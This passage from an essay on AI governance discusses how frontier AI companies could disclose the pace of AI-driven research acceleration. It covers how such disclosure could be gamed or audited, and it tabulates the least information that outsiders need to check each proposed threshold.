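A company could reveal less by publishing only whether its pace was below 1.5 times the baseline, between 1.5 and 2 times, or above 2 times, and giving the exact figure only to an evaluator. For July, Anthropic would have had to publish the middle range. Readers would have known that the pace was at least 1.5 times the baseline, and competitors would have learned very little about what caused the acceleration.

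Companies may also game whatever they have to report. Chan and colleagues expect that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. For example, it could report computing used by research agents as computing for ordinary experiments. An auditor has some protection because the categories have to add up to the total computing bill, so moving computing out of one category makes another look too large. The auditor would still need to inspect a sample of jobs, since that category could also be large because the company ran more experiments.

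If a company must report only the estimates it has, it can game the requirement more subtly by no longer making them. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary of a 2025 note by METR, lists this among the downsides of disclosure that METR acknowledged. A fixed schedule of measurements would prevent this. METR's note also suggests sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, which should make companies less afraid of what they might find.

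Cost is the weakest objection for companies of this size, although the practical burden is real. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older forum thread, quotes Anthropic as saying that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. A commenter who seemed to have inside knowledge said that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems while METR needed a model that stayed available, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. The commenter proposed that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too.

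Most of the other costs are small. Companies already track headcount, spending and computing for their own planning, and an outside organisation could run a staff survey in a few days. Finding skilled evaluators would be harder than funding them. If four companies each hosted a team of six, they would need 24 people who understood frontier research, held no shares in the companies and were willing to forgo jobs there.

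### The least disclosure for each threshold

Checking whether a threshold has been crossed rarely requires a company to publish its most sensitive material. For some thresholds, a definition fixed in advance and a small sample would be enough. The table lists the least a company would have to disclose for an outsider to check each threshold, and who would need to see it.

| Threshold | Least disclosure needed | Who needs to see it |
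|---|---|---|
| A score on a test | The date of first internal use, and access to the model soon afterwards with its safety filters off | An outside tester |
| A role filled, such as a research intern | A pass mark published in advance, and a trial on tasks that outsiders choose, with every human intervention counted | The public for the pass mark, evaluators for the trial |
| A share of the work | The rules for counting and weighting work, and a random sample of records to rate again | An auditor |
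| A level of staff uplift | All the answers to a survey that an outside organisation runs on a random sample of researchers | The public |
| A doubled pace | Dated scores for every model, released or not, on a fixed index with a fixed baseline | An evaluator for the scores, the public for the resulting band |
| A doubled pace caused largely by AI | The same scores, plus headcount, computing by use, efficiency gains and private interviews | An embedded evaluator who can publish a conclusion and a range |
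| A self-sustaining feedback loop | Research spending split between staff, experiments and agents, with efficiency gains and a measure of how much each new model helps | An auditor and an evaluator |
| A doubling the company expects | The dated forecast, with the models and period it covers, lodged with a third party for later publication | An evaluator at once, the public once the period has ended |
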